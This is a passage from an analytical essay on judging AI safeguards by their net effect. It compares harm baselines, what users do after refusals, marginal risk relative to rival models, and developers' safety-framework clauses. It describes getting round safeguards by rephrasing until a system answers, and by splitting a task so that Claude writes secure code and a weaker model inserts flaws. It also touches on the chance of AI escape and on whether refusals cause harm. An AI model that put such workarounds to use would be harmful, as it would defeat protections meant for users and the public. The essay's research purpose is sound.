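The economist Harold Demsetz objected to comparisons of this kind in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). Kenneth Arrow had argued that free markets invest too little in research compared with the ideal, and that governments should fund more of it. Demsetz replied that the real choice is between imperfect markets and imperfect governments. Showing that markets fall short of the ideal doesn't show that governments would do better. Demsetz called this mistake the "nirvana approach".

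The same objection applies to criticizing a chatbot for falling short of a good therapist, because many users have no therapist. Stamatis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6.9% of people with mental health disorders worldwide receive effective treatment. Suppose the invented population would suffer 60 harms a year without AI instead of 40. The guarded system's 50 harms would still be 35 above the ideal, but withdrawing the system would add 10 harms a year. Demsetz also warned against ignoring the cost of an improvement and against assuming that people could be different. We would make the second mistake if our ideal assumed that every suicidal user calls a crisis line when a chatbot suggests it.

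Demsetz's argument is a good reason not to base deployment decisions on how far a system falls short of the ideal, but that gap can still guide improvements. VERA-MH, for example, identifies the first failure behind each poor rating, so a developer can see what to fix.

An ideal also doesn't become easier to meet when other systems get worse. If the harm from competitors' systems rises from 45 to 60 a year, the guarded system looks better by comparison, but its gap to the ideal stays at 35. The ideal can change for other reasons, such as new evidence about what helps suicidal people, and Belli and colleagues expect their guidance to change.

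The law of negligence uses a similar idea. Someone with a duty of care must take reasonable precautions, and matching what others do isn't always a defence. In a US case from 1932, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most other tugs had no working radios either, but the court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. For doctors, courts have traditionally relied more on accepted professional practice. Neither rule requires zero harm, so the professional and feasible standards are more relevant to a duty of care.

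### Whether a response harmed someone

People also disagree about whether a particular answer harmed a particular user. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, define harm by comparing an action with a default action:

harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

U is how well things turn out for the person. E is the average over what might have happened under the default action, given what did happen. Taking the maximum makes harm zero if the person would have been no better off under the default action.

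Suppose someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and it gives them a crisis line number and ends the conversation. The person's wellbeing the next day is 50 on an invented scale from 0 to 100.

| Default action | Wellbeing under the default | Harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unguarded chatbot answers | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| No chatbot answers | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| The chatbot responds as a good clinician would | 80 | 30 | 0 |

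The reply harmed the person only if the baseline is a good clinician's response. The developer and the person's family could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the chatbot did harm, because they use different baselines.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes this outcome instead of a better one. Suppose a supportive reply would have raised the person's wellbeing to 80. Ending the conversation harmed them if the default is 60, but not if it is 45, even though a much better reply was possible. Neither definition determines the right default, so someone still has to decide what a chatbot owes its users.

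Richens and colleagues also show that averages can hide harm. In their example, half of all patients survive an illness without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But the first harms nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have survived untreated, 10% of all patients.

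The same can happen with a safeguard. If a system causes 20 fewer harms a year with the safeguard than without it, the safeguard may have protected 20 people and harmed nobody, or it may have protected 25 and harmed five others, for example people who gave up seeking help after a refusal.

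## What people do when a safeguard stops them

After a refusal, a person still has the question or problem that led to the request. Some people give up. Others rephrase the request or persist until the system answers. They may also try another AI system, use a search engine, or ask someone they know. Some may accept help offered with the refusal, such as a crisis line number. One person can do several of these things in an evening, so an evaluator should classify people by where they end up.

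### Adding up the reactions

Let s be the share of stopped people who react in a particular way, and h the rate of harm that follows. The overall rate of harm among the people the safeguard stops is the sum over all reactions:

H = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + s₃h₃ + …

The safeguard's net effect is the rate of harm if the unguarded system had answered all of these people, minus H.

Suppose that an unguarded answer leads to 10 harms per 1,000 people, giving up leads to 6, and moving elsewhere leads to 14, perhaps because people end up on a forum that encourages self-harm. (All these figures are invented.) If a share m of people move and the rest give up, then:

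H = 6(1 − m) + 14m = 6 + 8m

This equals 10 when m is 0.5, so the safeguard helps only if fewer than half of the people it stops move elsewhere. The break-even point depends heavily on how harmful the alternative is. If moving led to 30 harms per 1,000, the safeguard would do more harm than good once more than one person in six moved. If moving led to 8 per 1,000, the safeguard would help even if everyone moved.

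A fuller version includes the other reactions:

| Reaction | Share of people | Harms per 1,000 | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 40% | 6 | 2.4 |
| Rephrase or persist until the system answers | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Move elsewhere | 30% | 14 | 4.2 |
| Accept the help offered | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 8.8 |

The safeguard averts 1.2 harms per 1,000 people. People who get their answer by rephrasing have the same rate of harm as they would without the safeguard, so they reduce its net benefit but can't turn it into a harm. If a better-worded refusal persuaded another 10% to accept help instead of giving up, the safeguard would avert 1.6 harms per 1,000, a third more.

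The calculation assumes that people who move and people who give up would have come to harm at the same rate if they had received an unguarded answer. But those who move may be more desperate to begin with. If an answer would have led to 14 harms per 1,000 among those who move and 6 per 1,000 among those who give up, the safeguard would not have changed the rate of harm in either group, even though those who moved came to harm more than twice as often. So an evaluator has to know what happens to similar people who get an answer, as well as how the two groups compare after a refusal.

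### When the user wants to cause harm

For someone planning an attack, the danger lies in the help they obtain. If another source is just as helpful, moving leads to the same 10 harms per 1,000 as an unguarded answer, and the safeguard averts:

10 − [6(1 − m) + 10m] = 4(1 − m)

If 90% of people move to another source, the benefit is only 0.4 per 1,000, and if everyone moves, it is zero. It can't be negative unless the refusal pushes someone towards a more helpful source that they wouldn't otherwise have tried. In a conversation about suicide, however, the other source may be worse for the user than the answer they didn't get, so a safeguard can leave people worse off than if it didn't exist.

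### Effects before any refusal

Some people never make the request because they expect the system to refuse it, report them or close their account. Deterring would-be attackers is a benefit that refusal counts leave out. But deterrence may also harm people in distress, who might not mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot if they have heard it will cut them off. The evaluation therefore has to cover everyone who would have asked the unguarded system, whether or not they see a refusal.

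People may also take more risks because they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. For example, a parent might leave a child alone with a chatbot because its maker advertises it as safe. If a safeguard lowers harm from 10 to 8.8 per 1,000 risky conversations, an increase of about 14% in the number of those conversations would cancel the benefit.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim of this kind in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers responded to compulsory safety devices by driving less carefully, and that this offset virtually all of the lives saved. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the US government's estimate, and found no significant sign that it made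 drivers more careless. Risk compensation is therefore possible, but an evaluator shouldn't assume it is large.

### What users said they did after a refusal

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked people directly about refusals in conversations about mental health. They counted both a flat "I can't help with that" and redirection to another topic as refusals. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal. The researchers then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals.

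The interviews include most of the reactions above. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that the advice was right. Another participant came to accept the refusal as a machine being careful, but still felt that nobody could help. A third switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which couldn't go as deep as she wanted but gave her some guidance.

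Participants also explained why they might reject a referral. One woman avoided the US crisis line because she feared it would trace her location and the police would turn up. A man who was told to see a doctor after a remark about alcohol and ageing found the reply infantilising, and he was no longer sure what the system would do with what he told it. If he says less next time, the first refusal will have affected a later conversation, even if the system refuses nothing in it.

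In the survey, professionals and users rated the effect of example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64, both close to the midpoint. Ratings were higher for long-term effects (4.07) than for short-term ones (3.49), which fits the account of the man who changed his mind. But most of the examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, which over-represent bad experiences, and the ratings are opinions about what would happen to someone.

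The study is good evidence that these reactions occur, but it provides almost no information about how common they are, which Tang and colleagues didn't set out to measure. If exactly one of six randomly chosen users had moved to another chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for the share who move would run from 0.4% to 64%, which includes the 50% break-even point in the invented example. The real sample was also self-selected. People who gave up on chatbots, or came to serious harm, were less likely to volunteer, and those who took part described past events from memory and may have forgotten refusals that didn't upset them.

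Whether someone accepts help may also depend on what the chatbot does when they first say no. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), researchers ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion of outside help until the chatbot stopped making them. Developers' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent, and all four Claude models were among the least. A test of only the first reply would miss this difference. Because the users were simulated, the results can't show whether persistence leads more people to accept help or drives more of them away.

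### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the block lasted four weeks. It let researchers see what people do when they suddenly lose an AI system, although it wasn't meant to prevent harmful answers. The researchers compared the change in Italy with the change over the same period in countries that still had ChatGPT, a method called difference-in-differences.

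Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 software developers in Italy, France and Portugal who used GitHub, a site for sharing code. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, the Italians' output fell by 6.4% relative to the others. Output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently, but didn't change significantly among more experienced developers. Novices, at least, don't seem to have found a full replacement for it.

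Bonabi and colleagues argue that few people switched to other AI. They found that Google's, Meta's and Anthropic's general-purpose models weren't yet available in Italy, although they didn't consider Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had launched that February. They also tested whether developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, an AI code-completion tool. If they had, output should have fallen less in the programming languages that Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2% in those languages and 8.5% in the others. The researchers treat these results as similar. The gap is within the margin of error, but it is in the direction switching would produce, so some developers may well have switched.

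Others got around Italy's ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from the rest of the European Union to estimate how often Italians would have searched for circumvention tools without the ban. On the first working day, actual searches were 52 points above the estimate on Google's 100-point index, and over the week they averaged 21 points above it. Like secret AI use in a control group, circumvention shrinks the measured effect. If 30% of the Italians who relied on ChatGPT kept using it, a measured fall of 6.4% would imply a true fall of about 9%.

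Bonabi and colleagues tried to deal with this by looking only at the first week, when they thought circumvention would be rare, and got similar results. But the search data suggest that Italians were looking hardest for a way around the block during that week.

The effect on work is also less certain than either study suggests alone. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian developers released about 50% less software in the first two working days and then recovered. They replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and finds a short-term increase in output among less experienced developers. That contradicts the result for novices in *Beyond Code*, perhaps because one team studied a few days and the other several months.

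*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) reports that scientists use ChatGPT more in countries that prohibit it. In a sample of 15,299 preprints, estimated use was about 2 percentage points higher in countries without access, but a smaller sample showed no significant difference. Even a reliable gap would not show the effect of the prohibition, because those countries differ from others in many ways, including how much help their scientists need with writing in English.

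All this evidence comes from the early days of chatbots. Someone who lost ChatGPT today could choose from many rivals, so more people would probably switch now than did during the Italian ban.

### Blocked websites and online communities

A study of pornography websites gives the clearest breakdown of what people do when they lose access to something online. Since 2023, 25 US states have required these sites to check that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, blocked everyone in most of those states, while its two biggest competitors ignored the laws. A developer whose system refuses requests that rival systems answer is in a similar position to Pornhub.

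In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) followed about 550,000 US internet users who had agreed to install tracking software. The software ran on the user's device, so it recorded visits even when the user hid their location from the website. The states introduced their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare users whose states had just lost access with users elsewhere.

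| What happened to every 100 hours on the top adult sites | Hours | Share of the hours the blocks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that never restricted access | 50 | – |
| Continued through circumvention | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 | 20% |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 | 20% |

The restrictions reduced total time on adult sites by about 10%, which was 20% of the time they could have affected. The pattern held for several weeks, and few people moved to obscure sites outside the top 25.

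If we treat the shares of hours as shares of people and use the harm rates from the invented example, 60% of people get what they wanted, and half of the rest move elsewhere. The safeguard would have no net effect, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 + 0.2 × 6 = 10. The shares for AI could be very different. The panel included only adults, although the laws aim to protect minors, and its software didn't record private browsing. About 87% of the devices were desktop computers, while most people watch pornography on their phones.

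*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google searches to study the same laws, comparing affected states with a weighted mix of unaffected ones. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were down 51%, searches for a large site that didn't were up 48.1%, and searches for circumvention tools were up 23.6%. The similar size of the first two changes doesn't mean that nearly everyone moved to the other site, because each percentage is a share of a different starting number and searches don't measure visits. In the device data, there was three times as much circumvention as movement to other sites.

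Displacement can also change the people who move. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer active members and newcomers on the new sites, but posts by one of them, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before. A count of users alone would suggest that the restriction had worked, even though the harm that followed each move may have risen.

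### Limits on companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or partner, so losing access to one can mean losing emotional support. On 25 November 2025, Character.AI, a large companion service, stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), it was easy to sign up with a false age, and anecdotal reports suggested that young people still got in.

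Some teenagers left Character.AI when it tightened its filters. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), one described quitting after the service started blocking even hugs. Others left after making friends offline, which suggests that some would have left without the new filters. Reddit posts like these don't show how many of those who quit switched to another chatbot.

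Users who give up may also be harmed. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI classifier judged relevant to teenagers. Users described both comfort and dependence, and they reported grief or distress even when they knew the companion was artificial. An evaluator who assumes that users are safe once they stop using a companion would miss that distress. But people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably more attached to it than most, and the classifier couldn't verify anyone's age.

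A much larger withdrawal took place in China. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a rule introduced in July forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to pull their companion apps, and that users were grieving. Researchers would need data from outside those three companies to find out how many users moved to other services.

Age limits clearly don't keep all children off chatbots. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. The share might have been even higher without the limit, so this result doesn't show that the limit is useless.

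### Physical hazards

Public-health researchers have studied substitution for much longer, and they often find that it is incomplete. In one well-known case, Britain removed carbon monoxide from its household gas supply. Household gas had been involved in more than 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963. In *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew reported that annual suicides by all methods fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was rising in most other European countries. If everyone had turned to another method, the total would not have fallen.

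This is a strong reason not to assume that everyone a safeguard stops will find another way. But the comparison with AI is limited, because a suicidal crisis can pass before someone finds an alternative, while another chatbot may be only seconds away. People are probably more likely to switch when the alternative is that easy to reach, as it was for users of adult websites.

### How to measure displacement

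A provider's logs can show that someone rephrased a request or came back the next day, but not what the person did elsewhere. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 people, of whom 300 rephrase and get an answer and 700 leave. The logs would be identical whether those 700 gave up or moved elsewhere. In the invented example, if all 700 give up, the rate of harm is 7.2 per 1,000, so the safeguard averts 2.8. If all 700 move elsewhere, the rate is 12.8, so the safeguard adds 2.8.

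Logs can also be misleading. Pornhub blocks people by their internet address, so its records would show visits from a blocked state falling to zero. Yet 60% of the affected hours continued, with the visits appearing to come from somewhere else.

A better method is to vary the safeguard at random. A provider could compare two wordings of a refusal, or two thresholds for borderline requests, without switching its protections off. It should assign accounts to a version before anyone makes a request, and then compare everyone assigned to each version rather than only the people who met a refusal, because a strict filter and a lenient one stop different people. Even this design would miss some deterrence, since users in both groups see the same news stories about what the system refuses. Introducing a safeguard in different regions at different times, as happened by accident with the state laws,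 can help capture that deterrence.

Researchers then have to find the outcomes outside the logs. They can survey people in both groups later about what they did next and how they are, although those who came to harm may be the least likely to reply. A panel that records visits to many services, like the one Brown and colleagues used, doesn't depend on memory. But its members have to agree to be tracked, and people who know they are being watched may avoid asking about suicide or weapons. The best evidence would combine the two methods with random assignment, so that researchers know where people went and whether the safeguard caused them to go there.

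Harm is so rare that measuring it directly takes a very large trial. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 8.8 harms per 1,000, a trial would need about 100,000 stopped people in each group. Displacement is much easier to measure. A random sample of 400 stopped people, if they all replied honestly, would show the share who had moved elsewhere to within about 5 percentage points. That would be enough to tell whether the share was clearly above or below a known break-even point. Finding the break-even point is harder, because it depends on how much harm follows each reaction.

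## Comparing with other AI that is already available

If one AI system refuses to answer a question, the user can often ask another company's system. One argument for weaker safeguards is that, when a similar system will answer, a refusal prevents little harm and mostly inconveniences legitimate users. By October 2025, at least six large developers had safety policies that took other companies' models into account, according to the GovAI review by Williams and colleagues.

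The earlier example of an uplift formula shows when the argument works. In that example, 100 people a year attempt an attack, and each success causes one unit of harm. Their average chance of success is 8.5% with the unguarded assistant and 3.5% with the guarded one. If attackers always use the most helpful system available, the safeguard's benefit depends on the best alternative:

| Success with the best other system | Harm without the safeguard | Harm with the safeguard | Harm averted |
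|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (no better than no AI) | 8.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 4% | 8.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 7% | 8.5 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 8.5% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 |

A rival AI makes the safeguard redundant only if it helps attackers at least as much as the assistant would without the safeguard. In the 4% case considered earlier, removing the safeguard would still more than double the harm.

### Origins in the debate about open models

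The argument comes from a dispute about open models. Their developers can't withdraw them, monitor how people use them, or stop anyone from training away their refusals. Critics feared that open models would help people make weapons, malware and fake images, while defenders replied that much of this help was already available. The policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* suggested a way to make the dispute more precise. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the brief recommended considering the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or older technologies.

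Kapoor and colleagues developed this idea into a framework with six steps. One of their examples was sexual images that people make of others without consent:

| Step | Their answer for fake sexual images |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Individuals and groups make images of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | People have long used Photoshop for this, and a bot using older AI made over 100,000 images of women |
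| 3. Describe existing defences | Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit coordinates removals |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | Users can adapt open models to show a specific person, and no longer need much skill |
| 5. Ask how easy it is to defend against | Nobody can recall the models, but a crackdown on versions made for this purpose is feasible |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Safeguards on future models won't stop misuse of existing ones |

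They concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case, even though photo-editing software had existed for decades. An older tool is a poor substitute if it takes much more skill to use.

In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk from automated tools that find software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance. Astra is a closed model, but it shows how quickly a finding of low marginal risk can go out of date.

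Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They claimed only that those six studies didn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

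The baseline can also be a closed release of the same model. Evaluators then need to measure how well the closed version's safeguards work in practice. They will overestimate the risk that open release adds if they assume the safeguards are perfect, and underestimate it if they compare only the models' abilities.

### How small increases add up

When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, a natural baseline was a person with a search engine. As more capable models came out, developers could include them in the baseline. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen named the two options in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. These roughly correspond to R(none) and R(other), although a 2023 baseline includes some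 AI, since ChatGPT was already popular that year.

Alaga and Chen warn that total risk can build up unnoticed with a post-AI baseline. Suppose developers may release any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from the riskiest model available. If each release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is 1.1ⁿ times the original:

| Releases | Increase over the previous model | Risk (original = 100) |
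|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 10% | 110 |
| 2 | 10% | 121 |
| 4 | 10% | 146 |
| 8 | 10% | 214 |

After eight releases, the risk is 2.14 times its original level, even though every developer has kept to the rule. If the rule had used the original level as a fixed baseline, the second release would have broken it.

Developers can also get around a limit on each release by taking smaller steps. A model that would add 20% to the risk breaks the rule, but two releases that each add 10% are allowed and together add 21%. How fast the risk rises also depends on the number of companies. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the risk rises by about 10% a month, even though each company can call its own contribution negligible.

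*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It calls the practice a "slippery slope", particularly for open models, which nobody can recall if the total risk proves too high.

The European transport rule mentioned earlier also uses a moving baseline, but it permits no increase in risk. Comparing a new model with the riskiest one available sets a much lower standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

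### Whether attackers would switch

An equally capable model without safeguards only helps attackers who know about it and can use it. Williams and colleagues question whether either condition holds. Information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, so an attacker may stay with a famous assistant and never try the more dangerous one. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a closed model to an open one may require powerful hardware and the skill to set it up.

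An equally helpful alternative cancels the safeguard's benefit only for those who switch to it, as in the earlier calculation for people who want to cause harm. In the example, the safeguard averts 5 units of harm when no other AI system helps. If 80% of attackers know about the alternative and 75% of those would switch, then 60% switch and the safeguard still averts 2 units. The attackers it stops are probably less skilled, since experienced attackers are more likely to know their options.

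A developer also has to show that the other model is as dangerous as it seems. Williams and colleagues divide this into three steps. The developer has to show that the other model has passed a capability threshold, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the developer's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk.

The first step is difficult even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on press releases and on tests that it can't compare with its own. The second step is no easier, because competitors keep some safeguards secret and different techniques can give equally good protection.

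Mistakes in either step can lead a company to weaken its safeguards when it shouldn't. The risk is greater when the company can choose among several rivals. Suppose five rivals have equally good safeguards, but the company's estimates of them contain random errors. One rival will look worse than the others by chance, so a company that uses the weakest-looking rival as its baseline will tend to set the baseline too low.

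### Combining models

A third condition is that attackers gain nothing by using two models together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with 300 tasks, made from 100 programming problems with three possible security flaws each. Each task required working code that deliberately included one of the flaws.

Claude 3 Opus could write the code but refused to add flaws. Weaker open models often agreed to add them, but many couldn't write good enough code. So the researchers asked Claude for an ordinary, secure program and then asked a weaker model to insert a flaw. For comparison, they also had each model do both steps alone.

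| Weaker model | Alone, one request | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone never produced flawed code that met the test, so an evaluator who tested only Claude would have reported a perfect safeguard. But for someone who had Llama 2 70B, access to Claude with its safeguards in place raised the success rate by about 39 percentage points. For someone with all three weaker models, the success rate would rise from 25.3% with the best of them to 49.7% with the best combination.

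GPT-4 graded the results, the test problems were synthetic, and newer models have since replaced all the models used. Success rates generally rose as either model in a pair became more capable, so Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow.

The experiment shows that a guarded system can add to the risk from other available AI without giving a harmful answer. This undermines the assumption that a second model adds no risk once a dangerous one is available. Two models with weak safeguards and different strengths could be more useful to an attacker than either one alone. The experiment doesn't show how much Claude's refusals prevented, because it didn't include an unguarded Claude for comparison.

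### Harm that grows with the number of users

The argument depends on people looking for the most harmful system. Attackers may do this, but someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for it. Williams and colleagues call harms from unintended behaviour "accident risks" and point out that these risks are likely to grow with the number of people exposed.

Suppose a guarded assistant has 100 million users and causes 2 accidental harms per million users a year. A rival with weak safeguards has 20 million users and causes 8 per million.

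| Situation | Harm from the assistant | Harm from the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant keeps its safeguards | 200 | 160 | 360 |
| The assistant weakens them to the rival's level | 800 | 160 | 960 |
| It keeps them, but 10 million users move to the rival | 180 | 240 | 420 |

The rival's existence doesn't protect the assistant's 100 million users. Even if strict safeguards drove a tenth of them to the rival, total harm would be less than half what it would be with weak safeguards. Strict safeguards would lose their whole advantage only if all 100 million users moved to the rival.

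A developer could therefore have a good reason to relax a safeguard against malware but no reason to relax one that protects people in a suicidal crisis. A general policy of relaxing safeguards in response to competitors' behaviour would treat both cases the same way.

### When several developers could cause the same harm

The argument is also weak when the risk is that an AI system escapes human control. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping. A second, independent model with the same chance raises the total to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, so it adds almost a full percentage point even though someone else is already taking the same risk.

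With large risks, the result is very different. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system determines what happens, and there is a 90% chance that its developer has failed to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is then:

(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

With only two developers, the risk is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, although the total risk is very high, at 89.28%. Each of the three could correctly claim a marginal risk of 2.88 points relative to the other two. These three estimates add up to less than 9 points, so no developer's estimate includes the remaining 80 or so.

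This example contradicts a common criticism of marginal risk, that with three to ten leading developers, each must account for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. That is roughly right when the risks are small and independent, but when they are large, several developers would each be enough to cause the catastrophe, so removing one changes little. An additional developer also adds less risk than independence would suggest if all the developers use similar technology that turns out to be safe or unsafe for everyone.

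The critics' stronger objection is that the calculation treats the other developers' behaviour as fixed. If all three could agree not to build the system, they would eliminate the whole 89.28%. A third competitor may also push the other two to take more risks, an effect not included in the 2.88 points. At odds this bad, even a developer acting alone would have reason to stop, so the difficulty may be assuring each developer that the others will stop too.

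Courts have dealt with a similar problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works at five mines, none of which provides protection. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can point out that the worker would have become ill even without its mine, so its marginal contribution is zero. The five contributions add up to zero, even though the worker has cancer. Preventing the cancer would have required at least four of the five companies to protect the worker.

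Under the usual legal test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened "but for" its conduct, so all five companies would escape liability. Some jurisdictions therefore set that test aside when several parties contributed to a harm, and hold each of them liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers could be held liable in this way if, for example, someone used several models to make sexual images of one person. A company that had introduced a safeguard and later weakened it to match a rival would find it particularly hard to defend itself, because it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They describe this as a possible risk for companies, not as a full legal analysis.

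### What developers' policies allow

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer will manage severe risks. The six that referred to competitors' models did so in different ways:

| Developer and version | Baseline | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires |
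| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival that passes a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower the safeguards it requires |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | Google may adjust its recommended security level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Everything else available, including other advanced models | A model may not count as a critical risk |
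| Microsoft, February 2025 | Current tools and information, including open models | A model may not count as having a dangerous capability |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, "such as internet search" | A model may not count as having a dangerous capability |

Under the first three policies, the company considers competitors when it decides how strong its safeguards should be. Under the other three, it uses the comparison to help decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards at all. This second use can have a larger effect and is harder for outsiders to notice, because a company that never classifies a model as dangerous has no special safeguards to lower.

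#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the most detailed conditions. When it introduced the clause, OpenAI promised to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, announce any adjustment, and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

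If two companies both follow the last condition, neither can use the other to justify weaker safeguards than the other's. But both could still follow a third, careless company down until they are only slightly safer than it is. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the policy allowed this if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be "small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and to press the US government to regulate.

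The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that Anthropic compared its models with a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed them without safeguards. It considered competitors only later, when it decided which safeguards to require. A rival's actions in 2025 could therefore lead to weaker safeguards for a model that counted as dangerous against the 2023 baseline.

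Anthropic published a new policy in 2026, so the 2025 clause is no longer a reliable guide to what the company will do. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still using the framework in September, when it classified Astra as its first model with critical cybersecurity capabilities. A revision could keep, narrow or remove the clause about competitors.

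#### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's clause mainly concerns security against model theft. The rationale is that some measures benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. This is plausible for theft, because someone who can steal or download an equivalent model elsewhere has little need for Google's, but it is much less plausible for accidents.

Google's comparison also changed during 2025. The version the Frontier Model Forum quoted in June referred to widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September version drops that requirement and refers instead to publicly available models with weaker security.

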